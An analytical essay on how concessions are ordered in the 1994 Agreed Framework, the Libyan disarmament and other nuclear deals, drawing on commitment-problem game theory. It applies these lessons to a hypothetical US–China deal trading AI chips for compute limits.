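# The order of concessions in the North Korean and Libyan disarmament deals, and in a possible US–China trade of AI chips for compute limits

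## The question and the concepts it needs

Sequencing is the order in which the parties to a deal carry out their promises. It matters most when two governments distrust each other and no court has authority over them, because each then wants the other to move first. The dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme is a standard example. The United States Institute of Peace paper *A Practicable, Verifiable Plan of Action* describes the two opening positions. The United States offered to provide economic benefits, energy and security guarantees after North Korea had dismantled its programme and allowed thorough monitoring. North Korea offered to scrap its weapons programme step by step if it first received security guarantees and substantial benefits. Much of the dispute was about order, though the two governments also disagreed about content, since North Korea refused to give up its civil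 nuclear programme.

The United States and China would face the same problem if they ever traded access to American AI chips for limits on computing power. As of early December 2026 neither government has announced such a deal, so any lesson drawn from the nuclear cases is an argument by analogy.

### Three orders

Relief here means whatever the party that accepts limits gets in return, such as fuel, a power station, chips or an end to sanctions. It can come at three points.

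- Relief first: the party that wants the limits pays before it gets any.
- Relief alongside: it pays in stages, and each stage matches a limit that it has verified.
- Relief after: it pays only once the limits are in place and verified in full.

Verification means collecting enough evidence to judge whether a party is keeping its promise.

Analysts usually class the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, as relief alongside. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea had to freeze its reactors at the start and was to receive fuel oil every year, while full inspections and dismantlement were required only as construction of two new power reactors progressed. The Six-Party Talks of 2003 to 2009, which added South Korea, Japan, China and Russia, belong in the same class. Their principle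 was "action for action", under which each step by one side earns a step from the other. PBS (2008) reported that North Korea invoked the phrase when it agreed to let inspectors resume work. Any deal that proceeds in paired stages like these is called phased reciprocity. Libya, which renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003, is the usual example of relief after, because within months it had given up most of what it had promised to, an approach called front-loaded disarmament.

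These labels are rough. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* dates the end of the US travel ban to February 2004, when American teams were still removing equipment, so Libya's relief also came in stages. None of the three deals is a clear case of relief coming first. North Korea asked for that order but did not get it, so there is little evidence about it.

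### Making the material for a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when slow neutrons hit them. In practice, this is plutonium-239 or highly enriched uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a technical survey for the US Congress, treats getting this material as the main obstacle and reports that many experts think building the weapon itself is relatively easy. Disarmament deals therefore concentrate on the plants that make the material. The usual benchmark is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per weapon, though a skilled designer can use less.

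The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. The small reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, holds about 8,000 rods of natural uranium metal and can make roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, or about one bomb's worth. Operators have to remove the fuel before it builds up too much plutonium-240, which can spoil a weapon. The spent fuel then has to cool, for five months by one estimate. To reprocess it, workers shear off the metal cladding, dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and use organic solvents to separate the plutonium from the uranium and the waste. The process requires heavy shielding and large buildings, and a running reactor gives off heat. American visitors to Yongbyon in 2004 took the steam above the cooling tower as one sign that the reactor was on.

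Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb requires, and does not need a reactor. Natural uranium contains only 0.71 percent uranium-235, according to the glossary of *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001). A centrifuge spins uranium as a gas, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards and the gas near the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands in chains called cascades. Most modern power reactors that run on enriched fuel need 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium below 20 percent counts as low-enriched and will not make a bomb. Above 20 percent it is highly enriched, and weapons makers aim for about 90 percent.

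The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons, which makes negotiations harder. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting Americans a hall at Yongbyon that Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated held 2,000 centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the plant could fuel one small power reactor or, after alterations, produce 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Enrichment plants are also easier to hide from aerial surveillance than plutonium plants. Satellites can help confirm that a known reactor has stopped, but a ban on all enrichment means little unless inspectors can visit sites the state has never declared.

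Light-water reactors were the main reward for nuclear disarmament in the Agreed Framework. They burn low-enriched uranium and use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. North Korea's own designs were gas-graphite reactors, which run on natural uranium and use gas to cool the core and graphite to slow the neutrons. Critics in Congress said that the two new reactors would yield plutonium for 65 bombs a year, more than five times what North Korea could have made from the plants it was building itself.

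Albright and Higgins (2000), in *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*, agreed with critics that the two light-water reactors would discharge about 500 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 60 to 65 crude weapons. But they rejected the critics' comparison with North Korea's planned gas-graphite reactors because it left out the largest of the three. Together, those three would have made enough plutonium for about 40 to 55 weapons a year, of a grade that designers prefer. The case for light-water reactors is therefore that their plutonium is harder to extract, not that they produce less of it. North Korea's reprocessing plant could dissolve lightly used uranium metal, but light-water fuel is heavily used uranium oxide, and even Britain and France struggled to move from one to the other. An operator could remove the fuel early and get about 40 kilograms of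 weapons-grade plutonium per reactor, but inspectors would easily notice.

A light-water reactor is less useful for weapons than a gas-graphite one, mostly because cheating with it is slow and easy to see. That advantage holds only where there are inspectors. North Korea started up a small light-water reactor of its own in October 2023 with no inspectors present. Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues (2025) take seriously the concern that it will produce plutonium for warheads in *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea*.

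The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Its safeguards are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists three objectives for states under comprehensive agreements: to detect the diversion of declared material, to detect undeclared production at declared sites, and to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The third is by far the hardest. The agency promises "credible assurances" and says that absolute assurance is impossible. It hopes the risk of early detection will deter cheating. It cannot punish anyone, but it reports breaches to the UN Security Council, where governments decide what to do.

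### Freeze, disablement and dismantlement

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Negotiations with North Korea* (2021) describes the general formula of three decades of talks, in which North Korea halts, and sometimes disables, its nuclear programme in return for economic and diplomatic incentives. How much the side offering them gains depends on which of three things happens to a plant.

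A freeze stops nuclear activity but leaves the machinery intact. David Albright's 2017 account for the Institute for Science and International Security describes the freezes North Korea accepted as monitored halts, particularly at Yongbyon, so they did not cover any activity elsewhere. A presentation from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies on the 2007 shutdown judged it "readily reversible" at that stage, and recorded North Korea's position that anything more permanent would require matching measures from the other parties.

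Disablement makes a plant slow to restart without destroying it. *Hecker on Disablement* (Lewis, 2008) reproduces the list of twelve actions that Yongbyon officials gave Hecker. They include taking out the furnaces and lathes that make fuel, discharging all 8,000 rods from the reactor, cutting steel pipes in its cooling loop and removing the drives of the machines that shear spent fuel.

Estimates of how long this would set North Korea back differed. Quinones (2007), in *Bush's "Disablement" verse Clinton's "Freeze" of North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities*, thought a few days, because workers can quickly replace chains and motors. Hecker told Congress that North Korea would need six to 18 months to return to its old rate of production, depending on how far the work went, as The Korea Times (2008) reported. Hecker's estimate is more reliable because he had been to the site and had the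 full list, while Quinones, a former State Department officer, was relying on a partial description that the chief US negotiator had given at a press conference.

Quinones knew the earlier freeze at first hand, having lived at Yongbyon for almost six months in 1995. He recalls that the fuel factory had burned down, the machine that loaded the reactor had broken, and the water in the storage pond was too murky for anyone to find the spent rods. North Korea could not have restarted quickly even if it had wanted to. The label on a step is therefore a poor guide to how reversible it is, and the state of the equipment matters more.

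Dismantlement, which means destroying or removing the plant, is very slow. *A How-To Guide for Disabling and Dismantling Yongbyon* (2019), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, estimates that it would take four to ten years without IAEA supervision and ten to 20 years with it, at a total cost of between $250 million and $1.5 billion. Most of that time is needed to handle radioactive waste safely. The guide also describes a much more drastic form of disablement than the one used in 2007. Crews would pour concrete into the reactor's cooling circuits and the sealed boxes where technicians handle plutonium, which could make the main plants useless in under a year for about $4–6 million. A government that insists on full dismantlement before it concedes anything may therefore be asking the other side to wait more than a decade for anything in return, even though disablement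 could provide most of the security benefit in the first year.

### AI chips and what a limit would cap

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations in parallel, mainly the multiplications and additions that a neural network requires. Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run them after training. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP.

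Training a model takes less time with more chips. Suppose a training run requires 10^26 FLOP and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second in practice, about 40 percent of the peak speed of a leading chip of 2022. A single chip would need almost 8,000 years. The run would take about 19 months with 5,000 chips and about a month with 100,000, provided that fast connections let the chips exchange results during the run. A country that cannot buy chips in bulk can still train models, but they will be smaller or take longer to train.

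The United States controls part of this supply through export licences. AI chips are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and an exporter needs the Commerce Department's permission to ship controlled types to certain countries. The department can refuse a sale or approve it with conditions on the quantity, the buyer or the use. Customers can also get remote access to chips by renting them in a data centre abroad and using them over a network, so no chip crosses the customer's border. Chip relief means any easing of US controls on China's access to advanced chips, whether by sale or rental.

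A compute limit, the other half of the hypothetical trade, could cap either the stock, meaning how many AI chips a country may hold, or use, meaning how many FLOP anyone may put into training one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how outsiders might check each. To check the stock, inspectors could enter data centres, count the chips and install cameras, and they could begin at once if governments let them in. Checking use is harder. Most of the methods the paper surveys still needed years of research in 2024, and inspectors could not simply watch the biggest buildings, because several sites with a few thousand chips each might carry out a large training run together.

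Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of uranium on equipment, but a finished training run leaves no comparable residue on a chip. In 2007 North Korea handed over a sample of aluminium tubing to show that it had no enrichment programme for weapons, and American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on it. The traces may have been there before North Korea bought the tubes.

### Four properties of a step

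For sequencing purposes, the same four properties describe oil deliveries, reactor shutdowns and chip sales, though these have little in common physically.

1. Who moves first. Even in a deal whose text pairs every step, somebody usually performs before the other side has finished. A reactor can stop in a day, and the power station promised in return takes years to build.
2. How large the step is, as a share of everything its maker has promised. The Agreed Framework had rewards of both sizes: 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, which divides easily into shiploads, and two 1,000-megawatt reactors, which do not divide well at all, since half a reactor generates no electricity.
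3. How reversible it is, meaning how quickly and cheaply the party that took the step can undo it. A seller of chips can halt the next shipment but cannot easily recover the last one, whereas a landlord of rented chips can close the account.
4. How soon the other side would see a breach.

The last two together determine how much time there is to respond to a violation. If North Korea needs a year to restart a disabled plant and inspectors would notice in the first week, the United States has most of a year to respond. But if a plant can restart in days and inspectors come twice a year, it may produce plutonium before they discover the restart.

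## Why the order of steps matters when nobody can enforce a deal

A government that catches a breach in time can often do no more than stop keeping its own side of the deal, because it cannot sue. Schelling (1980; first published 1960) notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that companies count the right to be sued among their legal privileges. The right is valuable because few people would lend to a firm they could not sue. He also imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both want the deal, but once the prisoner is free he has no reason to keep his word.

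Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses the idea to explain why states sometimes fight when a settlement would have left both better off. He distinguishes it from another cause of war, in which governments hide their strength or resolve and have reason to bluff. Better intelligence would not solve a pure commitment problem, because one government has an incentive to renege even when both understand each other's motives perfectly.

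### Deals that change the balance of power

The incentive to renege is strongest when one side is about to become much more powerful. A rising state would like to promise its neighbour that it will not exploit its future strength. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and the neighbour will have to agree. In Fearon's account, the neighbour may fight now because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack.

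Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. Suppose that war would destroy a fraction d of what two states are bargaining over, and that one state's chance of winning will rise by Δ in the next period. If both states value the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight whenever Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. A sudden rise of 30 points meets this condition, but the same rise spread over six periods, at 5 points each, never does.

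A disarmament deal itself shifts bargaining power. Fearon gives the example of strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A state that gives up a weapons programme also loses bargaining power, perhaps before it receives its reward. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies the argument to a state that is close to building a superintelligent AI.

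Powell also discusses a model in which one state takes territory from another piece by piece. The two never fight as long as each transfer changes the military odds only slightly, but fighting can break out when a single transfer, such as a mountain pass, changes them abruptly. Small steps can therefore prevent fighting, but they don't necessarily protect the weaker state. Each new demand leaves it exactly indifferent between yielding and fighting, so it yields and keeps losing territory.

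### Dividing the bargain

Schelling's solution is to divide the bargain into small steps. In his example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and because both can see this, neither pays. If they instead take turns giving small amounts, each can test the other and stop at the first default, so neither risks more than one small payment.

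Suppose one government moves first and gives a second government benefits worth 150, and the second must then give up something it values at 100. In a single exchange, the second government gains 50 by keeping its side of the deal and 150 by taking the benefits and doing nothing. The first government can foresee this, so it doesn't provide the benefits.

If the deal is now divided into ten equal steps, the second mover receives 15 at each step and then has to give up 10, for a surplus of 5. If it cheats, it keeps the 10, but the first mover stops for good and the second mover loses the surplus from all later steps. The second mover also discounts future gains. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain one step from now is worth 90 percent of the same gain today. The discount can reflect impatience or the chance that the deal will collapse for an unrelated reason.

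| Steps still to come | What they are worth today | What cheating saves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 27.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.55 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

The second mover performs through step seven, when three steps remain, and cheats at step eight. The first mover already does much better than in a single exchange, because it has received seven-tenths of what it wanted and lost one slice.

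But the first mover can also predict that the second mover will cheat at step ten, when there are no later benefits to lose, so the first mover will not provide the tenth benefit. That makes step nine the last one, and the same reasoning rules out step nine, then step eight, and so on back to the first. If both sides are fully rational and know the schedule, the deal never starts. Splitting the deal into twenty steps does not prevent this. With the same discount factor per step, the second mover still wants to cheat from the third-to-last step onward, though the last three steps are now 15 percent of the deal instead of 30.

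The unravelling depends on both sides foreseeing a last step. Trade, fuel supply and market access can all continue with no fixed end. In that case, with a discount factor of 0.9, the future surplus is worth 0.9 × 5 / 0.1 = 45, far more than the 10 that cheating saves. The arrangement survives any discount factor above two-thirds but fails below that, and politics can push it below. If each step carries a 40 percent chance that a new government will scrap the deal, the discount factor is at most 0.6 and the future surplus is worth at most 7.5, which is less than cheating saves.

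Another way to protect the last steps of a schedule is to hold back a large reward until the work is complete. This gives the second mover a reason to finish, but one side always has to move last, and now it is the first mover, which can withhold the reward.

Conditional cooperation also requires that a side survive being betrayed, so that it can retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Conditional cooperation cannot work between them, however long they expect to live near each other, because the one who is betrayed dies. Similarly, a step in a disarmament deal is too large if the other side could use it to remove the government that took it.

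### Steps that nobody can take back

In the ten-step example, the first mover punishes cheating only by taking no further steps. It has no other punishment when the steps it has already taken are hard to reverse, as with delivered chips or destroyed centrifuges.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model this situation. In every period, two players each choose how much to cooperate, and neither can choose less than it did before. Each benefits from the other's cooperation but is made worse off by its own. Disarmament is one of their examples, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild.

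Irreversibility helps by preventing backsliding, but it also stops either player from punishing the other by taking something back. Each can only threaten to withhold further increases in cooperation. The players therefore cannot move to full cooperation at once, because they would have nothing left to withhold. For the same reason, cooperation has to keep rising without ever quite reaching its limit.

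Lockwood and Thomas's formula for the simplest case, where costs and benefits are proportional to the size of the step, makes the invented deal workable. The second mover does 26 percent of its work in the first step, 19 percent in the next, then 14, then 11, with each step 74 percent as large as the one before. At every point, stopping would save it exactly what the remaining steps are worth to it, so it gains nothing by stopping. After ten steps the deal is 95 percent complete, and there is still something to lose by stopping. This works only if the discount factor is above two-thirds, the same threshold as before. At or below that threshold, they find that no cooperation is possible.

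Where the burden of cooperating rises smoothly as cooperation deepens, the two sides stop short of the ideal however patient they are. Close to the ideal, another joint increase adds almost nothing to the common gain, but each side is as tempted as ever to shirk. In one of the paper's examples, the ideal level is 1 and the discount factor is 0.8. The best path the players can sustain starts at 0.4, goes to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, and slowly approaches 0.8. Half of the total increase comes in the first step, so gradualism in this sense means keeping something in reserve and is compatible with a large first step.

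Lockwood and Thomas also compare players who move at the same time with players who take turns. In the proportional case, very patient players can achieve almost the same either way. This suggests that who opens each round may matter less than the size of the steps and how much is still to come. But the model differs greatly from diplomacy, because its players are identical and see everything the other does, whereas a superpower and a small, poor state have very different amounts at stake.

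A small amount of reversibility helps sustain cooperation. Being able to undo some of its past cooperation makes a player more tempted to cheat, but the victim can retaliate in the same way, and when only a little can be undone, the deterrent outweighs the temptation. A reward that the giver can withdraw, such as rented computing power, should therefore support more cooperation than one it can only stop adding to.

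Time can also strengthen a deal by raising the cost of a breach. Chisik (1998) models trade agreements in which countries specialise and sink money into capacity suited to a particular partner. A breach then costs more every year, so the countries start with small concessions and can make larger ones later. A disarmed state that had rebuilt its economy around trade with its former enemy would be in a similar position, if sanctions relief lasted long enough to attract investment.

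### Learning whom one is dealing with

A large first step is risky if the other side may never have intended to perform. Suppose the first mover in the invented example also spends 100 in total and gains 150 from the other side's performance. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other side is a cheat that will take the first benefit it gets and do nothing. If they exchange everything at once, the first mover expects to lose 10 (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10). If it tries a tenth of the deal first and continues only if the other side performs, it expects to gain 26 (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26), ignoring the delay.

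*Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson 1999) studies partners who are unsure of each other in this way, decide together how much to put at stake, and can each cooperate or betray. They can also renegotiate, which means rewriting their plan as they go, and starting small is the only outcome that meets a strong condition on renegotiation. How quickly the partners find each other out depends on the assumptions. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 1999) describes an outcome in which honest and dishonest partners separate quickly, and contrasts it with the outcome under renegotiation.

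A state that plans to cheat and is patient enough to wait will carry out the small steps of a deal, then break it at the first large one. Small early steps therefore expose only impatient cheats, and early compliance is weak evidence of what a state will do when the stakes rise.

A government can also try to prove its good faith by making a concession first. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a version of this that he called graduated reciprocation, in which one superpower would announce and carry out small concessions, and go further if the other responded. In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled reassurance through costly signals. A cheat that expects to gain 150 will give up 10 to look honest, so the concession must hurt a cheat more than it hurts an honest state. Destroying a plant that is useful only for weapons does this, because an honest state has already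 decided to do without it.

Reassurance addresses rivals' doubts about a state's motives. It helps much less when everyone expects that state to become stronger, because its rivals worry about what it will be able to demand later, whatever it wants now.

### What small steps cost

Every extra step adds a chance for a dispute. If each step carries a 5 percent risk of a dispute that ends the deal, a ten-step deal has a 60 percent chance of being completed and a twenty-step deal has a 36 percent chance. Some of these disputes are about definitions, since each step may need its own line between performance and breach. Schelling observes that when the parties cannot see the thing they care about, they have to write the bargain in terms of something they can see, and may have to draw that line arbitrarily.

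Small steps make punishment more believable. In Schelling's example, a recipient of foreign aid may doubt that the donor will cut off everything, but it can believe that the donor will cut a little for each small misuse. He also notes that if one side can retaliate only on a large scale, the other can break its promise in steps too small to provoke retaliation. A deal that divides obligations into small steps therefore needs penalties that are just as small.

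A long schedule also gives a cheat time. The ten-step example leaves this out because it assumes that the first mover notices a breach at once. In the open-ended version, the second mover might stop performing but keep receiving benefits until somebody finds out. If detection takes three steps, the second mover has saved 27.1 and given up a future worth 36.5, so it loses by cheating. If detection takes four, it has saved 34.4 and given up 32.8, so it gains. Meanwhile, it may be building capacity at a site nobody is watching, and the large shift in power that Powell warns about may have happened before inspectors find the site.

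A party that earns a reward for every step also has a reason to divide its concessions into small steps and demand the most for the last ones. If completing nine-tenths of a disarmament plan still leaves one working route to a bomb, the final tenth may be worth nearly as much to the other side as the whole plan. Front-loaded disarmament avoids most of these problems by leaving little time for them, but it puts nearly all the risk on the state that disarms.

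### What each order should lead to

If these theories are right about the order of steps, the point at which a deal breaks down should depend on which side has already done what it promised.

| Order | Who bears the risk | Where trouble should come | What would count against the theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relief first | The side that pays | Soon after the last large payment that it cannot take back | The recipient accepts full limits with nothing more to gain |
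| Relief alongside | Both, for about one step at a time | At large or indivisible steps, near the end, and wherever a breach is hard to see | The deal collapses at a small, easily checked step with most of the benefits still ahead |
| Relief after | The side that accepts limits | After it has performed, when the payer delays, pays less or asks for more | The payer delivers everything although it has nothing more to gain |

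The theory predicts that few states will agree to disarm before they receive relief, unless they are desperate or have some other reason to expect that the relief will come. The order of steps therefore can't by itself explain why Libya accepted something close to this arrangement. In the Agreed Framework with North Korea, the theory predicts the most strain over the reactors, which were slow to build and could not be usefully delivered in parts, and over the inspections tied to them.

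The events just before a breakdown also help explain why a deal failed. If it failed because one side discovered a hidden plant, the order of steps may explain the failure less well than poor verification or doubt about the other side's motives. A commitment problem is more likely if neither side has learned anything new about compliance, but one has become stronger or already received most of what it wanted.

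## The 1994 Agreed Framework: a freeze first, inspections and reactors later

The Agreed Framework ended a crisis that had lasted 18 months. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. At the time, the IAEA was asking for special inspections at two sites to settle questions about the country's nuclear past. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken legal effect. In June, North Korean negotiators offered to give up their gas-graphite reactors if the West supplied light-water reactors.

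The two sides then argued for more than a year, partly about which concessions would come first. Lawrence (2020), in *Normalization by Other Means*, reconstructs the dispute from declassified documents and interviews with American negotiators. North Korea refused special inspections until construction of the new reactors had made substantial progress. US law prohibited delivering a reactor's nuclear components to a country not in good standing with the IAEA. The American delegation therefore asked experts in Washington how much of a light-water reactor could be built without those components. The negotiators set the inspections for that point in construction, an arrangement that became known as the "percent solution".

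### The sequence on paper

The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994 Between the United States of America* (IAEA, 1994) gave North Korea one month from signature to freeze its reactors and related plants, and required it to let the IAEA monitor the freeze. The United States had three months to begin delivering heavy fuel oil to replace the energy lost through the freeze. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, gives the amounts as 150,000 tonnes by October 1995 and 500,000 tonnes a year after that, until the first of two new reactors was complete. Both governments also had three months to reduce barriers to trade. An international consortium would supply the two reactors, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003, and the United States promised its best efforts to conclude a supply contract within six months.

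Most of the later steps depended on specified events instead of dates. The supply contract of December 1995 listed those events, and a White House fact sheet in USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995) describes the two sides' schedules as "mutually conditional". The table combines the two documents and adds what each side still held after each stage.

| Stage | North Korea's step | The other side's step | What North Korea still held | What the other side still held |
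| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First three months | Freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant | Letter of assurance from the US president, first oil, lower trade barriers | All its plants, 8,000 spent fuel rods and the facts about its past plutonium production | Both reactors, most of the oil, full diplomatic relations |
| Supply contract signed | Accepts routine inspections at sites outside the freeze | Commits itself to build, continues the oil | The same | The same |
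| "Significant portion" of the reactor project built | Complies fully with safeguards and accounts for all its nuclear material | Completes buildings and non-nuclear equipment | The plants and the rods | The key nuclear components |
| Key nuclear components start to arrive | Starts to send the spent rods abroad | Delivers the components | The plants | A working reactor |
| First reactor complete | Begins to dismantle its plants | Hands over the reactor, ends the oil | Whatever it has not yet dismantled | The second reactor |
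| Second reactor complete | Finishes dismantling | Hands over the reactor | None of the frozen plants | Later supplies of fuel and spare parts |

North Korea moved first with a freeze it could reverse. The closest American counterpart was the oil, which the United States could also stop at short notice. The harder concessions on both sides, inspections and reactors, were due years later and depended on progress in building the reactors.

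According to Lawrence, the American delegation's lawyer insisted that the Agreed Framework was a framework for action and summarised it as "We do stuff, they do stuff." Because it was not a treaty, the Senate did not have to ratify it, but the Clinton administration needed Congress to fund it every year.

### Eight years of implementation

Both sides met the first deadlines. North Korea announced on 18 November 1994 that it had frozen its programme, and the IAEA confirmed this ten days later. The first oil arrived on 16 January 1995, five days early, and the United States relaxed some of its trade restrictions on North Korea for the first time in 44 years.

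The reactor contract took 14 months instead of six because the United States and North Korea disagreed about who would supply the reactors. The United States wanted South Korea to build them and pay much of the cost. North Korea feared that South Korean reactors would look like an investment in reunification under the government in Seoul. In March 1995 it threatened to end the freeze if it had no contract by 21 April, six months after the framework was signed. The compromise described the South Korean model as an advanced design of American origin and called for an American firm to coordinate the project.

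The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium based in New York, was to deliver both the reactors and the oil. The United States, Japan and South Korea founded it on 9 March 1995, according to KEDO's history. One line of NTI's chronology mistakenly gives the year as 2003.

KEDO was short of money from the start. Secretary of State Warren Christopher promised Congress that the United States would contribute no more than $30 million a year, and Congress ruled out spending American money on the reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* put the cost of the reactors at $5–6 billion, most of which South Korea and Japan were to provide. Nine years of American payments at $30 million a year would have equalled about 5 percent of that sum. Congress could also block the reactors later, because some critical components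 would come from an American company and probably required a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could reject.

Many members of Congress disliked the order of concessions in the deal. Senator John McCain complained that North Korea would not begin dismantling anything until it had a complete reactor worth $2 billion, and that nothing forced it to account for plutonium it had already diverted. Gary Samore, who defended the deal for the administration, replied that the negotiators could not have obtained immediate inspections. They had concentrated on the 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium in the spent rods and on stopping work on the larger reactors.

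By 1998 the shortage of money was affecting the freeze. A senator opened *Senate Hearing 105-652* by asking why KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on its oil deliveries. North Korea had begun maintenance work on its reprocessing plant, and in April it stopped packing the spent rods for storage. In September it agreed to resume packing, and the United States reaffirmed its commitment to supply the oil.

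The oil was late, but most of it arrived. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 1.9 million tonnes delivered by 31 July 1999 (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 1999). If the annual 500,000 tonnes had arrived evenly, the total by then would have been about 2.04 million, so deliveries were roughly 7 percent short. KEDO supplied at least 45 percent of North Korea's heavy fuel oil needs, according to the chairman's statement in *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II*, a congressional hearing held about five years after the deal.

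The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO's members were due to sign a $4.6 billion cost-sharing agreement on 31 August 1998, according to a lecture published by ICAS, the Institute for Corean-American Studies. North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan that same day. Congress then cut the money for fuel oil, though it later approved enough to keep the shipments going. Workers broke ground for the reactors in August 2001 and poured the first concrete in August 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. By then the first reactor could not have started before 2008.

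38 North's *KEDO* (2021), a memoir by a former KEDO employee, lists other unresolved obstacles. North Korea needed an expensive new electricity grid before it could use the power, the Senate had to approve a nuclear cooperation agreement, and the suppliers wanted insurance against accidents. The builders also had to import every pipe and nail by sea. The 2003 date was unrealistic even with prompt funding.

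Trade and diplomacy moved slowly too. The United States first relaxed sanctions in January 1995, but the next large easing came in June 2000, more than five years after the three-month deadline. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited Pyongyang that October, three months before the Clinton administration left office.

### What inspectors could not see

The IAEA could confirm that the frozen plants were idle, but it could not establish what North Korea had done before 1994. In September 1995 North Korea refused to let inspectors measure the plutonium in the spent rods or in the liquid waste at its reprocessing plant. The IAEA objected that it could never verify the country's nuclear history unless it examined the rods before they went into storage. The United States sided with North Korea on the timing. It called the IAEA's requests "not implementable", and one American official said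 the agency's position would abrogate the Agreed Framework.

In July 1998, the General Accounting Office warned that North Korea might have removed waste to hide an earlier diversion. The State Department replied that withholding this information did not violate the deal (*State Dept Daily Briefing*, 1998). That was correct because full compliance was not yet due, but the delay risked the loss of evidence that inspectors would need once it was due.

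The trigger for inspections could also delay the reactors. American officials estimated that the IAEA would need three to four years to finish inspecting. If it started only after a significant portion of the reactors was built, the builders might have to wait years for permission to install the nuclear components. The United States therefore pressed North Korea to let the inspections begin early. North Korea was not obliged to agree and saw no reason to give up its leverage while the reactors were so far behind schedule.

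Inspectors had even less access outside the declared sites. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that thousands of workers were building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri, 25 kilometres from Yongbyon. The Agreed Framework gave the United States no right to inspect the site. North Korea first asked for a million tonnes of grain in return for one visit, and in March 1999 it accepted several visits in exchange for food aid and steps towards better relations. The inspectors who went in May found an unfinished site that contained no reactor or reprocessing plant and was unsuitable for reprocessing, and inspectors found the same conditions a year later. The episode delayed the reactor project. The United States had in effect made separate concessions for an inspection because the deal scheduled full safeguards so late.

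### What the freeze stopped

Estimates of the plutonium that North Korea gave up depend on whether it would have finished its two larger reactors. The small reactor could produce roughly 6 kilograms a year, so eight years of the freeze prevented up to 48 kilograms, or six bombs' worth. Lawrence estimates that the larger reactors would have raised annual production to around thirty bombs' worth, and Albright and Higgins gave a higher estimate. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the deal North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. That is plausible only if both large reactors would have started up by about 2000.

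The eight-year freeze also left the two large, unfinished reactors beyond saving, although the deal had not yet required North Korea to dismantle them. In 2010 a North Korean official described them to Siegfried Hecker as scrap metal. Lawrence calculates that North Korea had effectively given up more than 98 percent of its emerging plutonium complex. The two reactors made up about the same share of planned electrical capacity, 250 of 255 megawatts. Neither had ever run, so Lawrence's figure measures future capability.

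North Korea kept its working small reactor and reprocessing plant, along with 8,000 spent fuel rods, which American contractors packed into steel cans between 1996 and 2000. The CIA also believed that North Korea had unaccounted-for plutonium from before the deal, enough for one or two weapons.

### The collapse

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and reviewed policy towards North Korea for months. In January 2002 he called the country part of an "axis of evil". That year American intelligence concluded that North Korea was seeking the technology for a uranium enrichment programme, and the deal then collapsed within three months.

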